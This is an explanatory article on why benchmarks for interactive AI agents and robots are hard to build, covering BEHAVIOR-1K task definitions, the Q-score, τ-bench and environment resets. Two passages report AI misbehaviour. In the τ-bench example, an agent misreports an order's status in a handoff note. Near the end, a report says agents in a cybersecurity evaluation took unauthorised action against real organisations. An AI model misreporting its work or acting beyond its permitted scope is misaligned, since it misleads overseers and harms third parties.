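# Evaluating interactive AI agents and robots: why benchmarks lag and why they are hard to build

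## What an interactive test is, and in what sense such tests are missing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track progress. For most of the history of machine learning, the tasks were fixed items, such as an image to label, a sentence to translate or a question to answer. An interactive benchmark places an AI system in an environment that responds to it, such as a copy of a web shop, a simulated kitchen or a real table with a robot arm. The system takes many actions there, and the benchmark scores the result. Researchers need such tests because AI systems now operate software and move objects, and a list of questions gives only weak evidence about either skill.

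Interactive tests are harder to build, repeat and interpret than question lists. Some observers go further and say that robotics, in particular, has had no shared benchmark. Dozens of interactive tests exist, so this complaint needs to be more specific before anyone can check it.

### Two tests, from input to score

In a multiple-choice chemistry test, a program sends a language model a question with four possible answers, and the model returns a letter. If the letter matches the answer key, the program adds a point. The model's answer doesn't change the next question. Anyone who has the test file can give another model exactly the same questions, which takes only enough computation to generate some short answers.

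Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, uses booking a flight as an example. In a typical version, the test program first loads a database of flights, customers and reservations in a known state. It gives the AI system a customer's request and a few tools, such as one for searching flights and one for making bookings. The system searches and gets a list of flights. It might then ask the customer, played by a second language model, which of two dates would suit, and the reply changes what it looks for next. It eventually calls the booking tool, which writes to the database, and ends with a message that the flight is booked. A grading program scores the attempt by checking whether the reservation is in the database, and the message doesn't count toward the score. The test program then restores the database and repeats the task, because the same system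 may approach it differently next time. τ-bench, a public test from 2024, covers retail and airline customer service in roughly this way.

The booking system is an *agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and observes the results as it goes. The database, the tools and the customer make up its *environment*, a word that also covers simulated scenes and physical rooms. One attempt at one task is a *run* (papers also call it an episode, rollout or trial), and a *reset* returns the environment to a chosen starting state before the next run. For a database, a reset means loading a saved copy. For a robot that stacks blocks, it often means that a person puts the blocks back by hand. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes its author doing this many times.

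A language model cannot click a button or book a flight on its own. It needs a *harness*, the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model, with neither making a mistake, if they use different harnesses.

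The part that decides what to do next is the *policy*: the rule or trained model that turns what an agent or robot observes into its next action. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write policies as programs, gives a compact definition. At step $t$ the policy receives an observation $o_t$, combines it with a memory $h_t$ of earlier steps, and returns an action $a_t$ and an updated memory:

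$$(a_t, h_{t+1}) = \mu(o_t, h_t)$$

The environment takes in $a_t$ and returns the next observation, a reward that measures progress, and a signal for whether the run is over. Then the policy acts again. Some policies sample actions from a probability distribution, so the same observation can lead to different actions on different runs.

In robotics the policy is now often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and outputs robot movements. It controls a particular *embodiment*, meaning one robot body with its own arms, hands, cameras and base. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* lists sensor placement, motor types, slack in the joints and heat build-up among the hardware factors that often matter more than the algorithm.

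### Why a recording cannot replace the run

Robotics researchers have large collections of recordings of people steering robots through tasks. They could conveniently cut these into test items, each pairing a camera image with the movement the person made next, and score a policy on how often it gives the same movement. Image recognition made great progress with tests of this kind.

Suppose, though, that the policy closes the gripper two centimetres to the left of where the person did. On a real table the mug would tip over, and the next camera image would show it tipped. The next image in the recording still shows the mug safely in the gripper, because the person grasped it successfully, so the recording can't test how the policy responds to its own mistake.

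The mathematics is short. Write $s_t$ for the state of the environment at step $t$, suppose for simplicity that the state determines the observation, and write $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$. The probability of a whole run is then

$$P(\text{run}) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The term $p(s_0)$ describes the starting state, and the last term describes how the environment responds. The term between them is the policy, which applies at every step. Changing the policy therefore changes the situations that come up, even when the task and starting state are the same.

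Imitation learning trains a policy to copy demonstrations. Statistical learning commonly assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but this assumption fails when later observations depend on earlier actions, and policies then perform poorly in theory and often in practice. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a training method that looks for a policy that performs well on the observations its own actions lead to. A useful test has to measure that same performance, which can't be done with observations recorded while someone else was acting.

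Scores on recorded data can overstate or understate how well a policy performs a task. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, calculates that a policy that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that any mistake is fatal. A policy that notices and corrects its mistakes might finish nearly every time with the same 99% accuracy per step, and recorded data would not distinguish the two policies. Scores can also be too low when a task has several good solutions. A policy that lifts a mug by the handle may disagree throughout with a recording of a person lifting it by the rim, but still get the mug into the sink.

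More data helps only up to a point. To test any policy, whatever actions it takes, the dataset would need to contain the result of every action in every situation, which would make it a simulator.

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as interactive if the system's earlier behaviour affects what it meets next and this dependence matters to the judgement. A task with a single tool call can qualify, if the result of the call changes what the agent sees or how the grader scores it. A dialogue test with a script that fixes every later question does not qualify, however long it is, and neither does a coding test that runs a submitted program only to check the final product. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar criterion, but requires that the model's actions influence future states, observations or rewards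 "beyond a single test instance". Taken literally, this would exclude any test that resets fully between tasks, including tests of flight booking, so the definition from Xuan and colleagues is more usable. They do not want every benchmark to become interactive. Where a fixed input and a final answer already contain the evidence, a question list costs less to run and is cleaner.

### The claim of absence

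According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a broad yearly review of AI, researchers have proposed many benchmarks for multi-agent coordination, for people working with AI, for tool-using agents and for physical robots, but these "remain underdeveloped" because such domains are hard to standardise. Physical tasks involve unpredictable environments, diverse hardware and a range of valid approaches, which make repeatable scoring difficult. The report presents this as a continuing problem, saying that the 2025 edition had already highlighted how difficult it is to benchmark complex, interactive forms of intelligence. This is a weaker claim than saying that the tests do not exist.

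The explanation fits robots much better than software. A copy of a website can start from the same state every time, and testing an agent on it requires no robot. Of the reasons given, only the range of valid approaches applies well to software, and designers can handle it reasonably well for many tasks by checking only the result. WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, checks the final state of the site and leaves the route to the agent. Stanford HAI reports on several such software tests in the same chapter, and some of them are "underdeveloped" in a different sense, because the best agents have improved so fast that the tests have little room left to measure further progress. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the best agents went from 15% to 93% in about two years.

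The claim that interactive tests are missing is plainly false if it refers to their number. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language-model agents, describes a rapid expansion of agent tests, with gaps. New robot tests also keep appearing. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) sets a single specification for data collection, resets and scoring on physical robots, and *RoboDojo* (2026) combines simulated tasks with physical ones that outside teams can attempt through remote access to its robots. The table gives a selection of tests. The software counts come from Stanford HAI, and most of the robot counts come from *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*. For older robot tests, the table gives the year of the paper the survey cites.

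| Type | Test | Year | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and desktop | WebArena (websites) | 2023 | 812 |
| Web and desktop | OSWorld (desktop computers) | 2024 | 369 |
| Web and desktop | Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 2024 | 40 |
| Web and desktop | MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 2024 | 75 |
| Simulated robot | RLBench (short manipulation tasks) | 2020 | 100 |
| Simulated robot | CALVIN (linked tabletop tasks) | 2021 | chains of five subtasks |
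| Simulated robot | LIBERO (tabletop tasks from instructions) | 2023 | several suites |
| Simulated robot | BEHAVIOR-1K (household activities) | 2024 | 1,000 |
| Simulated robot | RoboCasa365 (kitchen work) | 2026 | 365 |
| Physical robot | FurnitureBench (furniture assembly) | 2023 | 8 furniture models |
| Physical robot | RoboArena (paired comparisons) | 2025 | no fixed set; evaluators choose |
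| Physical robot | RoboChallenge (tabletop, hosted robots) | 2025 | 30 |
| Physical robot | GM-100 (varied manipulation) | 2026 | 100 |
| Physical robot | *UMI-Bench 1.0* (tabletop) | 2026 | 10 |
| Simulated and physical robot | *RoboDojo* (manipulation) | 2026 | 42 simulated, 18 physical |

Task counts are a poor guide to how much a test covers. One FurnitureBench assembly is a long job, while many of RLBench's hundred tasks amount to picking something up or pressing something. BEHAVIOR-1K has many tasks, and they are long. Its developers chose them by asking people where they would most want a robot's help. It is also the source of the much-repeated figure that robots complete about 12% of household tasks.

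When BEHAVIOR-1K's developers launched a public competition around it in 2025, The Decoder's *BEHAVIOR-1K is set to become for robotics what ImageNet was* presented it as the shared standard that robotics had lacked, since nearly every research group had used its own set-up. (ImageNet is the labelled image collection that image-recognition researchers competed on for years.) That was true of physical laboratories, but researchers working in simulation had already converged on a few tests, which had created a different problem.

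### What 582 robot papers show

The survey of VLA papers is the best available check on how far "underdeveloped" is true of robots. It covers work from January 2023 to May 2026 and treats a score as evidence of progress only if four conditions are all met: the benchmark separates the best models from each other, the metrics capture the capability the paper claims, the procedure permits comparison between papers, and the inference from the test to real use is valid. The survey concludes that current practice fails on all four.

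There is strong evidence that widely used tests do a poor job of separating the best models. Three simulated tests (LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv) account for over 70% of the papers that report any simulation results. On LIBERO, several recent models score above 98% and are within about two percentage points of each other, a gap that may come from random seeds or from which saved version of a model was tested. This is called *saturation*, when top scores are so high that a test no longer separates systems. Harder tests exist, but fewer than 30% of the papers used them. The survey puts strong recent models at around 40–55% on one of these, RoboCasa, an earlier and smaller version of RoboCasa365. However, the survey's own appendix lists one 2026 model at 79.2%, so RoboCasa may become saturated too.

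Papers report a narrow range of metrics. Nearly all (98.3%) give a success rate, but only 29.6% give a figure for speed of response, 16.7% for statistical uncertainty and 4.0% for safety. The survey's appendix shows that 57.9% of papers give success rates but no figures on latency, safety or confidence intervals. The survey calls success rate the "sole metric" in these papers, though some may also report other measures, such as partial progress through a task. The lack of improvement over time is perhaps more telling than the low percentages. A third of the 48 papers from 2023 gave some measure of uncertainty, compared with 11.0% of the 319 papers from 2025 and 19.5% of those from the first five months of 2026.

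Results from different papers are hard to compare mainly when they come from physical robots. Each group tends to choose its own robot, objects, scenes and definition of success, and many report only 10 to 20 runs per task, although the survey recommends at least 50. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot policies, also says that differences in hardware, environments and procedures between institutions make results hard to reproduce. Standard physical tests exist, as the table shows, but few researchers use them. Of the roughly forty physical-robot evaluations listed in the survey, only two used a public test, GM-100 in both cases. The rest were custom tasks or demonstrations.

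The survey's verdict is most qualified on the condition that scores support inferences about real use. Papers often present scores from general-purpose simulated tests as signs that a system is ready for the physical world, but the survey finds that these scores correlate only weakly with real performance unless somebody has calibrated the simulator against the robot in question. SimplerEnv, which reproduces particular real robot set-ups in simulation, closely tracked real performance on the robots it was designed for, but then failed to predict how some newer models would perform. Simulated scores can therefore be good evidence, but within limits that most papers don't state.

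The survey describes prominent public research better than it describes robot companies' private work, because its sample came from community-maintained paper lists, a daily selection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Google Scholar. It covers manipulation and leaves out robots that only walk or navigate. It also overstates one gap. The main text says that no VLA benchmark supports the evaluation of coordination between several robots, yet the appendix lists RoboFactory, a simulated test in which two to four arms have to work together without colliding. RoboFactory may well leave out some of the measures the survey recommends, such as communication overhead between robots, but that would be a gap in what the benchmark measures rather than the absence of a benchmark.

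### Where the gap lies

Software agents have many working tests, and laboratories share them, but what these tests measure is limited. Xuan and colleagues mapped a selection of well-known interactive tests and found that most focused on task success, while few measured whether an agent recovers from errors or copes with changed conditions. Coverage was thinnest for agents that work with tools, users, other agents and memory all at once in an environment that keeps changing. The tests are also less repeatable than they look, because a different limit on retries or a new version of the environment can turn a benchmark into a different test under the same name.

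Simulated robot tests have the reverse problem, because there are so many of them. The tests that everyone accepts no longer distinguish the best models, and those that still do aren't used widely enough for scores to be comparable. A developer can also pick the few tests on which its model does best, which *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* says defeats the purpose of having benchmarks.

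The word "missing" is most nearly right for physical robots. RoboArena perhaps comes closest to a shared test. In it, seven universities made 612 paired comparisons of seven policies on the same type of robot. But its evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, so it ranks the policies without giving a success rate for any fixed task. A shared test for homes is even further off. Of the roughly forty physical evaluations in the VLA survey's table, about five in six took place on a tabletop, and only one was at the scale of a house.

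## Defining a task and what counts as finishing it

"Clean the kitchen" is too vague to be a test item, even though a housemate could see what needs doing and guess roughly when to stop. One evaluator might fail a robot for leaving a pan in the sink while another might not look in the sink, so nobody could compare their scores. To turn the request into a test, a designer has to fix the kitchen's starting state, the objects in it, a time limit, and the *goal conditions*, which are statements about the kitchen that must be true at the end.

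One possible version of the test starts with two dirty plates on the table, a carton of milk on the counter and a stain beside it. The robot has ten minutes to get each plate into the dishwasher, the milk into the fridge and the stain off the counter. None of these four goal conditions covers the floor. Each of these decisions makes the test easier to repeat but moves it a little further from what the person asked for. BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated household benchmark, required such decisions for 1,000 activities, and its developers published most of the process behind them.

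### From a survey to 1,000 activities

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used public ratings to choose its tasks, whereas researchers usually choose the tasks in robot benchmarks themselves. The team collected 540 activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, and added more from the titles of how-to articles on the website wikiHow. Removing duplicates and anything their software couldn't handle left 2,090 activities. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, they recruited 1,461 people to rate activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each activity received 50 ratings. Scrubbing the bathroom floor came near the top and playing games near the bottom. The final thousand are the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from BEHAVIOR-100, the team's earlier and smaller benchmark.

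This is better evidence of demand than a researcher's guess, but it doesn't show that people badly want help with every activity on the list. The 909 activities are 43% of those in the survey, and the average rating was only 5.16. The respondents were also more often white, male and in their thirties than the US population. About 6% reported a disability, although disabled people may have more to gain from household robots than most.

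More importantly, the team filtered the activities before the survey, so respondents never rated the ones the simulator couldn't represent. It dropped steaming clothes because of the physics, sweetening food because a robot can't judge sweetness by sight, and setting up a nativity scene because the goal language can't describe such a precise arrangement. It also dropped everything that involves other people or live animals, which would rule out helping someone out of bed. The ranking therefore shows what people want most among the chores the team could simulate.

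### One task in logical form

For each activity, the team paid people without programming training to write a definition using objects mentioned in wikiHow articles about that activity. A visual editor turned their choices into the BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language (BDDL), which *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) had introduced for the earlier benchmark. BDDL is built from *predicates*, which are true-or-false statements about objects, such as "the candle is inside the basket" or "the apple is cooked". The writers combine these with logical words such as "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

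BEHAVIOR's documentation gives the full definition of a task called "assembling gift baskets". In plain form, it looks like this:

- **Objects:** four wicker baskets, four candles, four butter cookies, four pieces of Swiss cheese, four bows, two tables, a floor and the robot.
- **Starting state:** everything is in the living room. The baskets are on the floor, the candles and cookies are on one table, and the cheese and bows are on the other.
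- **Goal:** every basket contains one candle, one cookie, one piece of cheese and one bow.

Write $B$ for the set of baskets and $X$ for the set of candles. The candle part of the goal is then

$$\text{there is a one-to-one pairing } m: B \to X \text{ such that, for all } b \in B,\ \text{inside}(m(b), b)$$

The goal has the same line for cookies, cheese and bows, and all four lines must hold, which makes 16 conditions. BEHAVIOR's competition announcement paraphrases the candle line as "all candles must end up inside the baskets". A robot that dropped all four candles into one basket would satisfy the paraphrase but fail the formal goal. The formal version is surely closer to what the task's author wanted, and writing goals in logic has the advantage that the author must settle such questions in advance.

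The definition leaves the movements to the robot, which can carry the baskets to the tables or the gifts to the baskets. It also doesn't matter which candle goes in which basket. There are 24 ways to pair four candles with four baskets, and 24 for each of the other three kinds of gift, so $24^4 = 331{,}776$ final arrangements satisfy the goal. The simulator works out whether each predicate is true from the physical state of the scene, such as the positions of a candle and a basket.

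The time limit comes from the rules of the public competition, not from BDDL. BEHAVIOR's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2025 set it at twice the average length of the human demonstrations of the task, and the 2026 version cut this to 1.5 times. People recorded the demonstrations by *teleoperation*, controlling the simulated robot from a distance, so the limit reflects how fast a person can drive this robot rather than do the chore by hand. For 2026, BEHAVIOR lists 20,000 demonstrations totaling 1,950 hours, or just under six minutes each. On a task of average length, a policy that needed ten minutes would run out of time under the 2026 rule but not under the 2025 rule.

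### Partial credit and the Q-score

The *full-task success rate* is the share of runs that end with every goal condition met. On the gift-basket task, a robot that placed 15 of the 16 gifts correctly would fail, just like a robot that never moved. Srivastava and colleagues therefore introduced the *Q-score*, which gives partial credit.

To calculate it, the software first rewrites the goal as a list of alternatives $C_1, C_2, \dots$, called clauses. Each clause is a complete set of conditions that would finish the task in one particular way. The score for a run is

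$$Q = \max_i \frac{\text{number of conditions in } C_i \text{ that are true}}{\text{number of conditions in } C_i}$$

Taking the maximum gives the robot credit for the solution it came closest to, which BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* calls the "best-matched goal clause". The competition calculates the fraction at the end of each run, so a robot gets no credit for a condition that it met and later undid. The competition then averages the fractions over runs and tasks.

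A party-food task from the 2021 paper shows why the choice of clause matters. The robot has two trays, two sausages and two cherries. One tray must end up with both sausages and no cherries, and the other with both cherries and no sausages. Either tray can hold the sausages, so there are two workable clauses. Each has eight conditions: two sausages on their tray, two cherries off it, two cherries on the other tray, and two sausages off that one. If the robot puts both sausages on tray 2 and then runs out of time, it meets two conditions in the clause that assigns the sausages to tray 1 and six in the other, so $Q = 6/8 = 0.75$. Without the maximum, the robot could lose credit for which of two equivalent trays it chose.

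The formula can give a robot credit for doing nothing. In the same task, a robot that does nothing scores 0.5 because four of the eight conditions are already true at the start. The sausages are in the oven and the cherries are in the fridge, so there are no cherries on the sausage tray and no sausages on the cherry tray. In a lunch-packing task from the same paper, the basket starts on the countertop where it has to end up, which is worth 0.25. The 2025 competition seems to have avoided or corrected this problem, since four entries scored exactly zero.

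Partial credit can also make very different policies look alike. Suppose three policies each attempt the kitchen task from the start of this section ten times. Policy A loads both plates every time but never manages the milk or the stain. Policy B does the whole job in five runs and gets stuck in the doorway in the other five. Policy C, for comparison, does everything except remove the stain.

| Policy | Conditions met, runs 1–5 | Conditions met, runs 6–10 | Q-score | Full-task success rate |
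|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| C | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0% |

The Q-score doesn't show that A never finishes and B often does. It ranks C above B, although C has never cleaned the kitchen. A, C and a robot that never moves all have a success rate of zero, so a policy can improve a great deal without raising its success rate. The success rate also doesn't show that A reliably loads the dishwasher, and some households might value A more than a robot that does either everything or nothing.

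Publishing both the success rate $S$ and the Q-score $Q$ lets readers calculate the average partial credit in the failed runs, $(Q - S)/(1 - S)$, which is 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 0.75 for C. That average still doesn't show which conditions a policy fails. The Q-score also weights all conditions within a task equally, so putting away the milk earns as much credit as scrubbing the counter.

The choice of measure can change a ranking. The competition ranks entries by Q-score. On the public test cases in 2025, the entry with the highest success rate (14.4%) had a Q-score of 0.183, while an entry with a success rate of 11.2% had a higher Q-score, 0.261.

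### Does success require the right ability?

A test has *task validity* if success requires the ability that the test is meant to measure, and only that ability. A test can lack task validity even if its grader judges every result correctly, because a robot may be able to succeed without that ability.

Whether a test is valid depends on what claim its score is used to support, as early experiments by Li and colleagues show. They trained policies to choose from ready-made actions such as "navigate", "pick" and "place". The "pick" action fixed an object to the gripper as soon as all the fingers touched it, so the robot didn't need to hold on to anything. With this help, the policies succeeded in 48% of runs at storing decorations, 42% at collecting rubbish and 77% at wiping a table. Making the robot travel through each movement instead of jumping straight to the final position lowered these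 figures by only two to six percentage points. When the researchers also simulated the physics of grasping, all three success rates fell to zero. The 77% is therefore reasonable evidence that the policy could choose the right steps in the right order, but not that the robot could pick up a cloth.

Cooking tasks have a similar limit. The simulator can't reproduce how fruit breaks up in a blender, so a rule replaces the strawberries, ice, lemon juice and agave with a smoothie when the blender runs. The task still tests whether a robot can find the ingredients and bring them to the right machine, but not whether it would notice lumps in the smoothie.

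A robot may also not need to understand language to score well. In the 2025 competition, the organisers gave each policy an identifier for the task it was attempting, and the formal definitions of all 50 tasks were public and fixed. A policy could learn what to do for each identifier without understanding instructions. That is acceptable in a test of household manipulation, but a high score would not show that a robot can do what its owner tells it.

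The "only that" half of the definition concerns robots that have the ability and fail anyway. A randomly generated scene might contain a basket too small for its contents. To reduce this risk, Srivastava and colleagues gave the people writing tasks a button that tried to set up the task in up to three simulated homes and checked whether the goal was achievable. Unstated requirements can also fail a capable robot. If the instruction is "put the fruit away" and the goal accepts only the fridge, a robot that uses the fruit bowl fails because of a requirement it was never given. A time limit adds a requirement too, because a slow, careful robot can fail a test of tidying. The limit may be justified, since speed matters in a home, but the score then measures tidying at a certain speed.

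### Folded well enough

Some goals are easy to put into logic, such as placing a candle in a basket, because the candle is clearly either inside or outside in all but a few positions. Many chores have no such boundary, so a designer has to choose one. By default, Li and colleagues count a container as filled when liquid takes up more than half its volume, and a door as open when its hinge has moved more than 5% of the way. A surface stops counting as dusty when fewer than 50 simulated dust particles remain on it. These rules give the same answer every time, but someone who asks for a full glass of water usually wants more than half a glass.

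In BEHAVIOR-100, opening a window a crack could switch a task from undone to done. Its successor, BEHAVIOR-1K, splits some predicates in two, so that "filled" and "empty" have separate tests and a container can be neither. If a task's author writes "not filled", it is treated as "empty", since that is probably what the author meant. This removes some absurd results at the boundary, but the designers still have to choose where the boundary goes.

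Folding is harder to define. In BEHAVIOR-1K, each cloth object has marked points, and the cloth counts as folded if those points are close enough together. A computer can measure the distances exactly, but they don't distinguish a neatly folded shirt from one squashed into a ball. A designer could add cut-offs for flatness and outline, but these might still not match what the shirt's owner considers good enough to put in a drawer, and two owners might disagree. Asking people to judge photographs would get closer to what they care about, but it would cost more and the scores would depend on the judges.

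A precise goal can also leave out important conditions. In one BEHAVIOR-1K task, the robot has to clean the bottom of an iron, which starts out switched on and sitting on an ironing board with a newspaper. The only goal condition is that the tarnish is gone, so a robot that removes it and leaves the hot iron beside the newspaper gets full marks. Reviewers rated how reasonable the BEHAVIOR-1K definitions were and gave them an average of 4.975 out of 5, and this one is reasonable as a description of removing tarnish. But a person making the request would also assume that the robot won't leave a fire hazard. Authors can add the condition that the iron is off only if they think of it, and every household task depends on many such assumptions.

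### New objects, new rooms, new words

A policy trained on 200 demonstrations of a task in one kitchen may work only in that kitchen. *Transfer* is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. To test it, designers change one or more features of the task and see whether the policy still works. They might replace a blue mug with a glass one, move the task to a different kitchen, start the robot by the window, or change the instruction from "put the mug in the sink" to "the cup goes in the basin".

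BDDL makes some of these changes easy because a definition can name a broad category. If a task calls for fruit, the software can choose apples, bananas or oranges, pick from several 3D models of each, and place them anywhere that satisfies the starting conditions. The competition has used only part of this range. According to the rules given to entrants in 2025, only the positions of the robot and the task's objects would change, while the object models and the background stayed the same (BEHAVIOR, 2025). The final scoring used a *held-out test*, ten cases per task that the organisers kept from the developers. It measured whether a policy could handle a new arrangement of familiar objects in a familiar room, which is a real but narrow form of transfer.

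Even limited variation can make a task much harder. Srivastava and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, on very simple tasks, each with a single goal condition. With everything in a fixed position, the Q-score for placing one object on another was 1. It fell to 0.83 when the starting positions varied and to 0.46 when the objects varied as well. For cooking, the corresponding scores were 1, 0.66 and 0.27, while the score for soaking an object dropped only slightly, to 0.93. These agents are long out of date, and because they were trained on the same kinds of variation, the experiment doesn't measure transfer to unseen cases. But it does show that variation can greatly affect one skill and barely affect another, so a designer can't safely assume that results from one task will hold for others.

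Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because the numbers of options multiply. If feature $i$ has $n_i$ options, the number of combinations is

$$N = n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_k$$

With 5 mugs, 4 kitchens, 3 wordings of the instruction and 6 starting positions, the task of putting a mug in a sink has $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 6 = 360$ versions. Testing each version ten times would take 3,600 runs, or 7,200 if each is tested in both daylight and lamplight. Ten test cases per task, as in the BEHAVIOR competition, would cover less than 3% of the original 360 versions.

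Designers can test fewer versions by starting from one standard version and changing a single feature at a time. This needs only $1 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 5 = 15$ versions, but it misses failures that arise from combinations of features. A policy might handle the glass mug in daylight and the blue mug by lamplight, but fail to see the glass mug by lamplight. Designers therefore usually test a sample of the combinations, and choosing the most informative ones is itself a statistical problem.

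## Test environments for software agents

Testing agents in software avoids many of the difficulties of testing in a kitchen. For example, a shop's database records the status of every order, so a program can check exactly what an agent changed. Researchers have built tests around copied websites, virtual desktops, command lines and simulated customers, but these environments still have faults that affect scores.

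### What the agent works with

WebArena runs copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a site where programmers share code. The agent reads each page as text or as a screenshot, then clicks, types or scrolls. Because the copies run on the researchers' machines, the agent can place orders and delete posts without affecting a real business.

OSWorld gives the agent a virtual computer with an ordinary operating system and programs such as a spreadsheet and a browser. The agent usually sees only the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. One script sets up the necessary files before a task starts, and another checks the result afterward, for instance by reading a particular cell in the saved spreadsheet. The test program resets the environment by loading a snapshot of the machine.

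In Terminal-Bench, the agent types commands into a text window to do jobs such as compiling a program, training a model or repairing a faulty configuration. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container, automatic checks and a worked solution. A container is a sealed package of files and software that behaves like a small separate computer, which the tester can discard after the run. The worked solution lets designers confirm that the task is possible. People wrote and verified the 89 tasks in version 2.0 by hand, but *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a rival test, argues that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from what developers do at a command line.

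GAIA is closer to a quiz. Its questions have short factual answers, which the agent has to find by searching the live web, reading files and using other tools. Only the final answer is scored.

In these tests, the agent generally gets the whole request at the start. A customer-service agent has to ask for details that the customer may not volunteer, and it also has to follow the company's rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests both skills. Its retail half has fictional records for 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent gets 15 tools and a document of shop rules, while a second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see. The airline half works the same way but has more complicated rules about baggage, refunds and changes.

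### From a request to a database check

In one retail task, the second model plays Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange two items for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will accept one with no backlight. The agent, GPT-4o, starts without this information.

Rossi first says he wants to make "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for his email address, he declines to give it, and the agent finds his account by name and postcode. He then describes only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the stock, finds that his first choice is unavailable, and offers two alternatives. Rossi picks the one without a backlight and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool, which changes the order's status in the database from "delivered" to "exchange requested".

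Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one, gets his approval and calls the exchange tool again. This time the tool returns an error, because it accepts only orders with the status "delivered". The agent passes the case to a human colleague, wrongly writing in a note that the order's status is still "delivered", and the conversation ends.

The shop rules had told the agent that it could use the exchange tool only once and should collect all the items first. The score for the run is

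$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first term is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed, such as the size of a refund, and 0 otherwise. Here the expected database has one exchange covering both items, but the actual one has an exchange for only the keyboard, so the run scores 0, with no partial credit.

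That seems fair, although the simulated customer contributed to the failure. Rossi's instructions said he wanted everything dealt with together, yet he approved a single exchange. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation of the simulation, but they also argue that real customers don't know a shop's rules either and that the agent has to cope with that.

Comparing databases works only if each task has one correct outcome. If Rossi had not had a fallback choice of keyboard, two good agents might have left the database in different states. The designers therefore rewrote the instructions after trial runs until they could find no ambiguity, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for faulty ones. As a result, the customers in these tasks know what they want more precisely than many real people do.

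The team also tested how much success depends on the rules by deleting them from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate on retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because common sense was usually enough. On airline tasks it fell by about 22 points, to 10.8%. A high retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows company policy, much weaker than a high airline score.

### Keeping the environment the same

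The easiest way to build a web test is to let agents use the real web, as the WebVoyager test does. One of its tasks is to add an iPhone 12 Pro to a shopping cart, which becomes impossible once the shop stops selling that phone. Two agents tested a month apart may also see different prices, layouts or pop-up windows. Steel.dev, which maintains a leaderboard for web agents, warns that WebVoyager set-ups are not fully standardised and that differences in set-up can cause small gaps between scores.

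A copy of a site fixes its contents and can also fix the date. In τ-bench's simulated airline, it is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, so if the clock ran, the correct answer to some requests would change as time passed. But a frozen copy becomes less like the sites people use, and its tasks may end up in the training data of newer models. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-4o for the τ-bench experiments in *Lost in Simulation* partly because the model was released a month before the benchmark.

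Designers can also change a test environment's contents for every run, so that an agent can't pass by remembering the answers. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, wrote 19 task templates for the software company Kamiwaza AI and generated 30 versions of each, with different files and data. Roig acknowledges that some versions of a task may be much harder than others.

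Resets can fail even when the contents are fixed. If the test program doesn't restore Rossi's order after the first run, the order still has the status "exchange requested", and the next agent gets an error on its first attempt even if it follows the rules. Agents that share one copy of a website can also interfere with each other, for example if one deletes a post that another has to find. Giving each run its own container or snapshot prevents most of this, but the harness can still disturb the environment. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of software repair, two harnesses spoiled 13 runs by supplying a different version of the JavaScript program Node from the one the grader used.

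Sometimes an agent's actions have effects outside the test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents in a routine cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. It has since changed the security of its evaluations. An agent that can attack a simulated network needs a test environment it can't escape, which is a much stricter requirement than a clean database.

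### When the customer makes the mistake

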